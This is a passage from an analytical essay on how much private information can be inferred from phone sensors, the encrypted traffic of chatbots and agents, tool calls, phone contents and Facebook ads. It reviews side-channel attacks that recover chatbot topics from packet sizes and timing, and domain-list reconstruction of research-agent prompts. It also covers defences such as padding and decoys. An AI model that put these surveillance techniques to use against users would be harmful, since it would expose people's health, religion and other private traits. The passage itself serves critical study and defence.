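In the national group, demographics alone did slightly better than GPS. An observer who already knew a few facts about someone's background would have gained almost nothing by also tracking their location. The student model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.72 when the researchers gave it more information, which suggests that it was fitting chance patterns. This is easy to do with 57 people.

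Müller and colleagues also trained separate models for different kinds of people, since a 22-year-old in a city and a 78-year-old in the country move about differently. They grouped people by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and rural residence, and by pairs of these traits. The average AUC was 0.52 and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved did not help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with more GPS records. When the researchers applied the national model to different groups, they found no consistent bias against minorities, though rural groups were repeatedly among those with the worst results.

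The failure is strong evidence against claims that a phone's movements alone reveal depression in the general population, though richer data might still do so. GLOBEM contains phone and wearable data collected from students over several years, so researchers can train a model on one year's volunteers and test it on another's. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression and concluded that they showed potential but did not yet generalise adequately. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of studies that used machine learning to detect depression, anxiety and stress in students, rated the quality of evidence as very low for every study.

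### Language models against a constant guess

A language model has already learned from its training text that depressed people may sleep badly and withdraw, so it might be able to interpret sensor data without further training on labelled data from hundreds of volunteers. Its inferences might also depend less on the quirks of one campus. The tests published in 2026 give this some support, but the improvements are small, and some come from information that a stranger wouldn't have.

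*OAK-Mind* used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, to judge whether students' depression had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. Students' answers to a two-question survey served as the ground truth. Four copies of the model each examined one kind of behaviour (sleep, activity, movement or phone use) using findings from the research literature. Another copy combined their reports, and a final one predicted the student's survey answers.

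| Method (share of depression changes correct) | GLOBEM, 124 students | College Experience, 40 students |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "stable" | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 with earlier prompting methods | 29–34% | 34–41% |
| Best trained classifier | 47% | 48% |
| *OAK-Mind* | 56% | 52% |

With the earlier prompting methods, the model did worse on GLOBEM than always guessing the same answer would, and about the same on the other dataset. The multi-agent version beat that baseline on both. Its lead over the best trained classifier amounts to about 11 students in the first dataset and fewer than two in the second. For anxiety, the lead was only one percentage point on each dataset.

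All the methods except the constant guess also received the student's first survey score, which is itself a useful predictor. Someone who scored zero cannot improve, and someone who scored very high has probably had an unusually bad fortnight and is likely to get better. The experiments did not test predictions from the first score alone, so they can't show how much of the 56% came from the phone data.

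In another test, the best model's accuracy depended on knowledge of each person's past. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, forecast which of four levels of anxiety and depression 215 students would report a week later. Always answering "normal" was right 55% of the time. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 60% of the time when given examples, and the best trained model 67%. But the trained model knew which student each record belonged to and had learned from that student's earlier answers. Without the student's identity, its accuracy fell to 55%, the same as always answering "normal", and it found no severe cases.

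A university that has surveyed its students for years might therefore make useful forecasts, but an advertiser or employer with only the phone data would probably do much worse.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, set a stricter test, in which the model had to score students from a year it had not seen, without knowing their earlier answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a summary of two weeks of behaviour and then predict a score from 0 to 6 using only the summary. During training, a prediction p for a student whose true score was y earned a reward of

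r = exp(−(p − y)² ÷ 2σ²)

with σ set to 1.2. A perfect answer earned 1, an answer one point out about 0.71, and an answer three points out about 0.04. Summaries that led to good predictions became more likely, although nobody had told the model what a good summary looked like.

On GLOBEM, the trained model's depression scores were off by 1.22 points on average. The best earlier method, which used no language model, was off by 1.26, and simple linear regression by 1.34. GPT-5.0, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 that was not trained for the task, was off by 1.68. The main results do not include the error from giving everyone the same low score, so it is unclear whether the trained model does much better than that.

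The gain was much larger when Fan and colleagues trained the model on one student dataset and tested it on another that used different devices. For depression on GLOBEM, the model's error was 1.43 points, while the best earlier method's rose to 3.19. Answering 3 for everybody could never be off by more than 3 points, so the earlier method did worse than a constant guess. That method could use only the measurements that researchers had matched between the two datasets, whereas the language model could use whatever each one provided. This is the best evidence so far that language models help with the failure to generalise, but both datasets cover only students.

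### Convincing explanations of the wrong answer

Language models can also explain their predictions, which could help a doctor, but the explanations can be misleading. In an example from Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.0 used two weeks of one student's data to describe the student as mostly homebound, with volatile sleep, frequent phone checking near midnight and very little contact with others. It interpreted these as signs of "recurrent hyperarousal, avoidance, and social withdrawal" and predicted an anxiety score of 4. The untrained Qwen model predicted 6, the maximum, but the student's actual score was 1.

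The record is dated 17 May 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many students at home, so staying in and seeing nobody may have been very weak evidence about this student's anxiety. Someone reading only the explanation would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Asking a model for an explanation first can make its predictions worse. When GPT-5.0 had to predict from its own written summary, its average error for anxiety on GLOBEM rose from 1.37 to 1.66 points. Without training, the model tended to pick out alarming days and overlook ordinary ones.

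In a case from *OAK-Mind*, a single agent examined all of a student's behaviour together and found worse sleep but more activity. It gave more weight to the sleep and predicted that the student's depression had worsened, but the student had scored zero both times. The version with separate agents had the same mixed evidence and correctly predicted no change. The researchers did not check whether its explanations in general were faithful to the sensor data, so it may give wrong reasons even when its predictions are correct.

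## What the traffic of AI assistants and agents reveals about their users

A student may openly tell a chatbot about depression that might barely show in their phone's sensor data. The company that runs the chatbot can read the conversation. Encryption hides the words from others along the route, such as the internet provider, the owner of a café's Wi-Fi or a government that taps the line, but they can still see when the connection is active and how much data it carries.

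Data crosses the internet in small chunks called packets. An observer can record each packet's size, time and direction. The observer can usually see domain names too, such as that of a clinic's website, because a computer normally sends the name unencrypted both when it looks up the site's address and when it opens the connection. The observer cannot see the rest of the web address, the page or anything the user types.

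The network traffic of AI assistants is unusually informative because chatbots stream their answers in tiny pieces and agents may contact dozens of websites to answer a single question. Agents also send readable requests to outside services, such as a map or a hotel search, and those services see far more than someone watching the network can.

### Why a streamed answer leaves a pattern

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Most chatbots send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready, so that users can start reading. Encryption scrambles each piece but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

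size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

where C is a constant. Suppose C is 100 bytes and an answer begins "Yes, money laundering is illegal". The observer would see packets of 103, 101, 106, 111, 103 and 108 bytes, and could subtract 100 from each to get the length of every token, including spaces and the comma.

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths, but few are plausible chatbot answers. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences back into text. It reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

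Timing can also give away information, as it does with messaging apps' delivery receipts. Some chatbots use a quick method to draft several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a roundup from February 2026, reprints the abstracts of two studies of this effect. In one, researchers used timing on open-source systems to distinguish topics such as medical advice and coding help with over 90% precision. In the other, researchers could tell more than 75% of the time which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the chatbot's wording varied more, their accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the drafting method.

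### One topic among 10,000 conversations

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, and the researchers put each version to a chatbot 100 times. They mixed these conversations with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to find the money laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. They used 20 of the 100 versions only for testing, so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a question from its training data.

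They repeated this for 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them, but the leak comes from how chatbots stream their answers, so a newer model does not automatically remove it.

The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier scores every conversation, and the observer flags those above some threshold. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier reached an AUPRC above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest was 71%, on a model from Amazon. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

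These scores are a poor guide to how well such surveillance would work on a real network. Random guessing would get an AUPRC equal to the share of target conversations in the test, which McDonald and Bar Or put at 50%. AUPRC depends on this base rate, unlike the AUC reported for gambling and depression, and very few real chatbot conversations are about money laundering.

McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic.

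| Share of target conversations found | Models with 100% projected precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 28 |
| 10% | 17 of 28 |
| 20% | 17 of 28 |
| 50% | 8 of 28 |

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, concluded that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people asking about sensitive topics. It also warned that the precision figures were projections limited by the size and variety of the test data.

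The warning deserves more attention than the headline. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target,

precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false positive rate)

For four of the models, projected precision at 50% recall was 10.5%. That is the result one would expect from a single false alarm in a test with 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,343) = 0.5 ÷ 4.77 ≈ 0.105

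If the test was that size, the difference between 100% and 10.5% depended on one conversation. Zero false alarms among 2,343 conversations is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.13%. At that rate, a classifier that found 20% of the targets would have a precision of less than 2%. The researchers took the median of five trials with different random splits, which makes a precision that low less likely. But showing convincingly that precision is at least 50% at 20% recall would have required testing about 150,000 unrelated conversations with no false alarms.

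The unrelated questions, on subjects such as rainbows, coding courses and plant cells, were also easy to tell apart from the target. A law student's question about tax evasion would probably produce an answer much more like one about money laundering, and real networks carry many questions this close to the target. An observer would need a separate classifier for each topic and perhaps for each chatbot. As *Detecting Shadow AI* points out, traffic analysis does not identify the user responsible, so a flag on a home connection could refer to anyone in the household.

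Other differences between the tests and real life would help the observer. Each test conversation had one question and one answer, whereas longer chats would produce more data. The classifiers also improved with more training examples. An observer could wait until the same connection had triggered several flags, which would remove many chance errors. McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound for these reasons, although they accept that the variety of real traffic could make the attack less accurate. The study provides strong evidence that streamed answers leak their topic, but it does not establish that a government could search a whole country's chats without an unmanageable number of false alarms.

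### Which of six kinds of request

Someone watching a network may want to know roughly what a person uses a chatbot for, rather than whether they are discussing a particular topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether encrypted traffic shows which of six kinds of request a user has made: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation, or attempts to get round a model's safeguards (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*).

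The packets carrying the user's request helped identify its type even without the answer. People who want a summary usually paste in a long text, so the median encrypted summarising request was 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other five types ranged from 78 to 283. A classifier given only the requests was right 52% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. One given only the answers was right 67% of the time on new questions. It most often confused code with mathematics, because both tend to produce answers in several steps.

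Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each chatbot, so the observer would have to know which one a person was using. That may not be hard to find out, since in another of their tests a classifier identified which of ten models had produced an answer about 96% of the time. But they ran small, freely available models on their own server and used only 60 different questions. A commercial service that shares its computers between thousands of customers would probably produce less regular traffic.

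### Padding, batching and waiting for the whole answer

Providers can weaken these patterns by padding each piece of the answer with random text of varying length. The internet company Cloudflare began doing so after Weiss and colleagues published their attack. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

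On a version of GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, padding reduced the classifier's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Although that score is still high, Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice, and the main experiment gives this view some support. In that experiment, every model that scored below 94% had a projected precision of 4% or less when the observer tried to find 10% of the target conversations.

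In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the researchers could not explain why. Injecting fake packets reduced the same model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Many such defences hide only one signal. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes two earlier ones, designed to stop observers from recognising websites. Attackers got round Tamaraw, which makes all packets the same length, by using timing, and WTF-PAD, which relies on random delays, by using packet sizes and directions. Sending equal packets at a constant rate hides both signals, but *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) says this requires more than 100% extra bandwidth and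 calls it impractical. A chatbot could handle the extra traffic more easily than a video site, since text takes up so little space, but users might wait longer for answers.

A provider could also wait and send the whole answer at once. The observer would then learn little beyond the answer's length and how long it took. But in their experiment, Pouryousef and colleagues identified the kind of request 37% of the time from the answer's total volume alone, about twice the rate for guessing.

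Microsoft suggests that users look for providers with protections, avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company's servers. A VPN makes it harder for the owner of a café's Wi-Fi to watch the traffic, but the VPN company can then watch it.

### Recognising the agent and its user

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they do more than write text. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that a web search produces one burst of traffic while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. Image generation begins with some text, then a pause and a large burst. The paper's system, AgentPrint, used such patterns to identify which of 50 agents someone was using, with an F1 score (which combines precision and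 recall) of 0.866 out of 1.

The agents a person uses can suggest their job, since doctors and programmers need different tools. AgentPrint ranked 12 groups of occupations for each user and included the right one in its top three for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models. The figure fell to 58.9% across all occupations. It was 69.1% for 49 real people, based on which agents they preferred to use. Guessing three groups at random would be right 25% of the time, and guessing the three largest would probably do better.

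*PersonaFingerprint*, the study of fifteen invented web users, also suggests that browsing style can be detected in encrypted traffic. Its classifier was right about 84% of the time when labelling traffic as one of the fifteen characters or "other". But it wrongly attributed about a third of the traffic from unfamiliar characters to one of the fifteen, and nearly all real people would be unfamiliar.

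Agents doing different tasks can also produce similar traffic. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on agents. The methods could infer some behaviour, but they confused tasks with similar traffic and often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work.

### Seventy to 140 websites for one question

A research agent breaks a question into searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a report. Some people and companies run these agents on their own computers so that no AI company sees their questions. A local agent visits websites over the user's own connection, so an internet provider or employer can see the names of the sites. When an agent runs in the cloud, the visits come from the AI company's servers instead.

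*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this list of names reveals. The agents studied visited 70 to 140 domains per request. Someone who asks about one disease might therefore leave a list of clinics, patient forums and medical journals that together suggest the disease, even if no single visit would.

To reconstruct requests, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five example requests with the domains an agent had visited for each. The model then guessed the request behind a new list of domains. Another language model compared the guess with the original request and scored it from 0 to 1 on several measures, including whether the two requests had the same purpose and subject and called for the same kind of source.

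Jeong and colleagues, who presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, report recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. That figure refers to the scores for purpose (0.77) and kind of source (0.735), not to the share of prompts recovered. The score for subject was only 0.52. By their standard, a question about work visas in southern Europe counts as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads, because an agent would visit many of the same sites for both. The standard is reasonable for an observer who wants to know what someone is doing, but a reconstruction can meet it while missing much of what the user asked.

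The scores come from only 20 test requests and one agent, GPT Researcher. On the same requests, the purpose scores for two other agents were 0.565 for AutoGen and 0.54 for Browser-Use. On a different set of requests, the score for GPT Researcher was 0.585.

An observer may miss some of the visits, for instance because many sites share the same hosting company. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with part of each list removed and measured how good the agent's report was when it drew on fewer sites.

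| Domains visible | Purpose | Kind of source | Subject | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 8.50 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 8.54 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 7.65 |

Removing 60% of the domains made almost no difference. The last row, where the observer sees only one or two sites, is the closest these tests come to a guess based on priors alone. It suggests that a vague reconstruction based on little evidence can score about 0.3 or 0.4, so the full list adds less than a score of 0.77 implies.

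Knowing when the agent visited each site did not consistently improve results. Seeing full web addresses, which encryption normally hides, raised the score for subject from 0.52 to 0.62.

### Nineteen traits out of 32

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer lasting facts about users. They used invented people with 32 traits each, including age, religion, income and political views. For each person, they chose five traits and had a language model write requests that stated or hinted at them. They spread the requests over seven sessions to imitate a week's use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, then inferred all 32 traits from the domains.

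An inference counted as highly accurate if it scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. After three sessions, most people had 6 to 10 traits inferred this accurately. After seven, most had 12 to 14. The often-quoted figure of 19 out of 32 is the highest for any one person.

An observer might achieve some of the best scores with little or no evidence from the traffic. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90, but most American adults have health insurance and few are veterans. If the invented people resembled the US population, an observer who guessed that everyone was insured and nobody was a veteran would score about as well. The scores for religion, between 0.73 and 0.77, are more worrying, though a guess of "Christian" would often be right. Traits that the researchers had worked into the requests usually scored above 0.7, while the others often scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

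### Decoy requests and shorter searches

Jeong and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent runs decoy requests alongside the real one. For example, while researching how to help a user's depressed friend, the agent might also compare yoga and meditation for better sleep. The user receives only the real report, but the observer sees the domains for both requests.

The researchers report that their defences reduced the attack's success by an average of 29%. That matches the average fall across six measures of prompt recovery when each real request ran with five decoys, which means running six searches to get one answer. The score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.565. Mixing all the domains into a completely random order weakened the defence and raised the score to 0.65, for reasons that are unclear.

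Decoys designed to suggest a different kind of person reduced the median accuracy for work-related traits by 24%, but by only 8% for demographic traits and not at all for everyday behaviour.

Visiting fewer sites seems better than adding decoys. An agent that used only a tenth of the domains wrote reports of about the same quality, and the observer's score for purpose fell to 0.61, the same as with one decoy. It would also save the user time and money, while running decoys takes more of both. But someone who needs information from a particular clinic's website has to visit it. Jeong and colleagues conclude that only network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, is robust, and their attack assumes that users have neither.

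### What the services an agent calls can learn

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each call names a tool, such as a route planner, and includes arguments, the details the tool needs. Whoever runs the service can read these calls and the results it sends back, but not the user's conversation with the agent. Requests every Friday for a step-free route to a mosque could suggest that the user has a disability and is Muslim.

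PrivacyTrace, a test by Duan and colleagues, measures how much such records reveal. It contains 67,950 tool calls from tasks involving travel, health, shopping and careers. The researchers had a language model infer 17 attributes of 1,000 synthetic users and varied the information they gave it.

| What the model saw | Attributes correct |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Metadata and order of calls | 14.53% |
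| Metadata, order and returned results | 24.54% |
| Metadata, order and arguments | 27.71% |
| The full record of one task | 26.25% |
| The full records of four linked tasks | 32.77% |

Most of the useful information was in the arguments and results, and very little was in the metadata and the order of calls. A service that saw only its own calls still did quite well, with 24.24% correct, so an observer does not need to see the whole task. The choice of model made little difference. Four models from 2025 and 2026 got between 25% and 28% right, although the most expensive cost about 23 times as much to run as the cheapest.

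The model almost never identified anyone. Four of the 17 attributes were direct identifiers (name, email address, phone number and government ID number), and the model got only 35 of 16,000 right, 34 of them names and one a phone number. These failures lower the overall average. Excluding these four attributes, the model was right about 34% of the time with the record of one task, compared with at most 24% for guessing. For attributes that an observer had a realistic chance of inferring, the trace therefore improved accuracy by closer to 11 percentage points than eight.

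Success was highest for citizenship (58%) and religion (50%), though guessing would account for part of both figures. Shopping tasks revealed the most, with 32% of attributes inferred correctly, and career tasks the least, with 22%.

In a further test, the model could abstain on attributes it judged the record did not support. It answered for 17% of the attributes. Abstaining made its answers much more reliable, but only 46% were correct.

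Duan and colleagues' result for metadata is compatible with *Whisper Leak*, in which classifiers recognised a topic without access to the text, because recognising one known topic is much easier than describing an unknown person. McDonald and Bar Or trained each classifier on thousands of labelled conversations to answer a single yes-or-no question. The model in PrivacyTrace had no such training and had to answer 17 questions, some with hundreds of possible answers.

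The studies also used different kinds of metadata. Packet sizes depend on the words in a chatbot's answer, so they reveal something about the content even when it is encrypted. The metadata in PrivacyTrace showed which tools an agent used and in what order, which may not distinguish a trip to a mosque from a trip to a dentist, since both can involve the same calls to the same route planner. Domain names are also metadata, but a fertility clinic's domain name reveals almost as much as the text of a request.

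The order and timing of traffic can help an observer choose between a few known possibilities. Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. Without packet sizes, the classifiers were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Distinguishing legal work from medical work in this way does not reveal the user's religion.

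Padding can't protect users from the services their agents call, because a service has to read a request to answer it. Duan and colleagues suggest making queries vaguer, sending less content and keeping a user's sessions separate, but they have not tested these measures. Separating sessions should at least prevent the gain that came from linking four tasks. Making queries vaguer will be harder, since a hotel search needs a city and dates.

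## What language models infer from phone contents and from the ads a person is shown

An app with permission to read a phone's calendar and contacts can learn much more than a hotel search service can from one request. Advertisers have long built profiles from structured data such as purchases and visited web addresses. A language model can also read the title of an appointment or the text in a screenshot. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See and tested it on people's own phones to find out what a company might infer from such material.

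### Five inferences from each phone

The researchers, most of them at Harvard, paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to install the app. Participants gave it access to their calendar, contacts, photos and current location, and, on iPhones, their reminders. The app uploaded up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, and ten photos it flagged as likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots. It collected no location history, so it could not reconstruct anyone's pattern of life.

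Two open models that Meta released in 2024 then analysed the data in two stages. In the first, Llama 3.3 read the text and Llama 3.2 Vision examined the photos. They drafted inferences about subjects such as health, politics and relationships from each kind of data separately. In the second stage, a model read all the drafts and picked the ones most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant saw and rated five of these inferences, each with the model's explanation.

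Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They gave the remaining 3.6% a neutral rating.

About a quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17.4% concerned money. Medical conditions made up 8.5%, religion 4.5%, mental health 2.6%, politics 2.4% and sexual orientation 1.4%. Some inferences were very specific. The system correctly told one participant that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took Concerta for it, and it gave another their car insurance policy number.

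Many inferences were about other people. Nearly 10% concerned a family member or a relationship and 2.2% concerned a child, while 23.9% used wording such as "you or someone close to you". The system inferred a pregnancy from an entry in one participant's calendar that contained a woman's name and the word "ultrasound". The participant confirmed that a sister-in-law, who had not installed the app or agreed to anything, was pregnant.

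When participants explained what was wrong with an inference or its reasoning, the most common complaint was about income, which accounted for a third of the errors. The system tended to assume that people who lived in a well-off area were well off. This may have caused more errors than usual, because about 29% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with about 8% of Americans. In another 19% of errors, the timing was wrong, for instance because the participant had since left a group. In 12%, the fact was about someone else. For example, the system inferred from photos that one participant rode horses, but the rider was the participant's daughter.

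Radway and colleagues call mistakes like the last one "accurate-adjacent", because an advertiser could still profit from them. Which family member rides would not matter to a saddle shop, but it would matter to a life insurer.

### Mostly reading, with little deduction

The system got most of its sensitive facts from entries that stated them almost outright. Radway and colleagues do not count these cases, but their appendix gives 45 examples with the model's explanations, and 43 of them cite something written or pictured on the phone. The participant who took Concerta had a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. Other explanations cite a court appointment, a rheumatology centre in the contacts, a screenshot of a betting app and an identity card from a correctional facility.

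A few of the 43 examples also mention repetition, such as frequent appointments with a psychiatrist, though the title of one appointment would have been enough to suggest psychiatric care. None depends on the timing of calls, sleep or journeys, which earlier researchers used to infer roles and illnesses.

The other two explanations cite only the neighbourhood. The system inferred that one participant was Mormon because many Mormons lived nearby, and that another was Hispanic because the area had a large Hispanic population. Both guesses happened to be right, but they relied only on the makeup of the local population, so anyone with a postal code and a census table could have made them.

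Participants most often rated inferences accurate when the model's explanation mentioned area codes (62%), calendar entries or reminders (59%), contacts (54%) or screenshots (53%). The model cited location most often, in 36% of its explanations, but location was not among these four highest-rated sources.

The model's explanations are not always a reliable record of what it used. One mentions a participant's browser history, which the app did not collect, although a screenshot might have shown part of it.

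Priva-See is therefore better evidence of how well language models read phone contents than of how well they detect habits. Such reading is still a serious privacy risk. A company could always have paid someone to read a customer's calendar, but doing so for millions of customers would have cost too much.

### What the 48.8% measures

Participants know whether they take a drug or have a court date, so their ratings are good ground truth for specific claims. The ratings are weaker evidence for vague claims because people readily accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. For example, one Priva-See inference described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependents, which would fit millions of Americans.

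The phrase "or someone close to you" makes a claim much easier to satisfy. Suppose that 5% of people have some condition and that a participant has ten close friends and relatives. If cases are independent, the probability that at least one of these eleven people has the condition is

1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 0.43

Without any data from the phone, a claim that would be right 5% of the time about a random person is now right 43% of the time.

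People also accept invented statements if they believe that an AI produced them. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest. In the study's reference group, favourable predictions attributed to AI scored an estimated 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and unfavourable ones scored 1.2 points lower.

Something similar may have happened with Priva-See. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate but with only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. Some may have disliked being misdescribed, but others may have been more willing to agree with statements they liked. The Barnum effect can't explain all the high ratings, though. Participants rejected 31% of the inferences, and people are unlikely to agree that they take a specific drug such as Concerta just to be polite.

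Showing each participant a few inferences that the system had made about someone else would have been a useful control. If those inferences had scored 30%, the phone's contents would have added about 19 percentage points. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 48.8% came from the phone data.

The figure also covers only the claims that passed the second stage. It measures the precision of the five inferences the system selected for each person and does not measure recall. If a participant had epilepsy and the system chose to mention a fondness for basketball instead, the epilepsy did not count as a miss. However, the system had to produce five inferences even for someone with an almost empty calendar, so an observer who could abstain might achieve higher precision.

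### The comparison with data brokers

Radway and colleagues note, for comparison with their own result, that major data brokers were only 24.4% accurate on age and gender. That figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which compared brokers' labels with survey panel members' answers about themselves.

The 24.4% is an average for 11 brokers on one narrow task, identifying men aged 25 to 54. About 26.5% of internet users belong to that group, so the brokers did slightly worse than someone choosing users at random. Even on gender alone, only 42.3% of the people they labelled male were men. Accuracy was lower in households with children, probably because several people shared a device.

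Other figures from the same study would put the brokers well above Priva-See's 48.8% accuracy. When brokers labelled people as interested in sport, fitness or travel, they were right 87%, 82% and 73% of the time. But 67% of the population was interested in sport anyway, 48% in fitness and 56% in travel.

| What brokers claimed | Correct | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
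| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

Neither comparison is fair, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about each person, while Priva-See could choose whatever it was most confident about. A fair test would compare their answers on the age and gender of the same people.

Radway and colleagues also describe their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because a large company would have more data, more computing power and better models. That seems right about what a company could do. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and ten photos is a tiny part of most people's collections. But a company that wanted to know one particular thing about every customer, such as who was pregnant, could not limit itself to customers whose calendars mentioned an ultrasound, so its precision might be lower than 48.8%.

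### From Facebook Likes to Facebook ads

Researchers knew long before language models that ordinary Facebook activity can reveal private traits. The 2013 paper *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, predicted such traits from the pages people had "liked". According to a summary from Data Science Lab, the model correctly distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

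These are AUC figures, like those for gambling and depression. Because most men are straight, the share of men it labelled gay who were actually gay could be far lower than 88%.

*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Facebook data improves on income predictions made from demographics. Likes and status updates from 2,623 Americans predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, which explains about 18% of the variation. Adding them to age, education and similar facts raised the share of variation explained by 6 to 16 percentage points.

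Both studies used what people chose to click or write, and both needed labelled data to train a model. A team in Australia has since used a language model with no special training to try to infer private facts from the ads Facebook showed people.

### Why the ads carry a profile

An advertiser can ask Facebook to show an ad to every adult in a country, but not all of them will see it. Facebook predicts which users will find the ad relevant, and advertisers compete to reach users. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that these predictions and this competition skew who sees an ad, even when the advertiser asks for a broad audience. The ad's content and budget both affected the skew.

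A person's ads therefore reflect some of what Facebook has predicted about them. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers select people by sensitive interests such as political beliefs, health causes and religious practices, but Facebook still predicted who would respond to each ad.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) used ads collected by the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plugin between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers' answers to questions about themselves provided the ground truth. After filtering, the data contained 435,314 ad views by 891 people. Gambling ads went more often to people in socially and economically vulnerable groups, and exposure to alcohol and political ads varied with age and gender.

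Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2025, first described each ad in words. It then read the descriptions from one browsing session, guessed six attributes of the person and summarised its reasons. Finally, it read the summaries from all of the person's sessions and made an overall guess. It had no access to the person's posts, friends or browsing history.

### Accuracy against two baselines

Chen and colleagues compared the model with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in Australia, according to the census or, for party, an election study. The model looks very good by that standard, but the volunteers were unlike the country as a whole. Nearly two-thirds were men, most had degrees, and 73% preferred Labor or the Greens. The last column shows the score from always giving the most common answer among the volunteers.

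| Attribute | Model, all of a person's ads | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Education (3 levels) | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment (3 types) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.2% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

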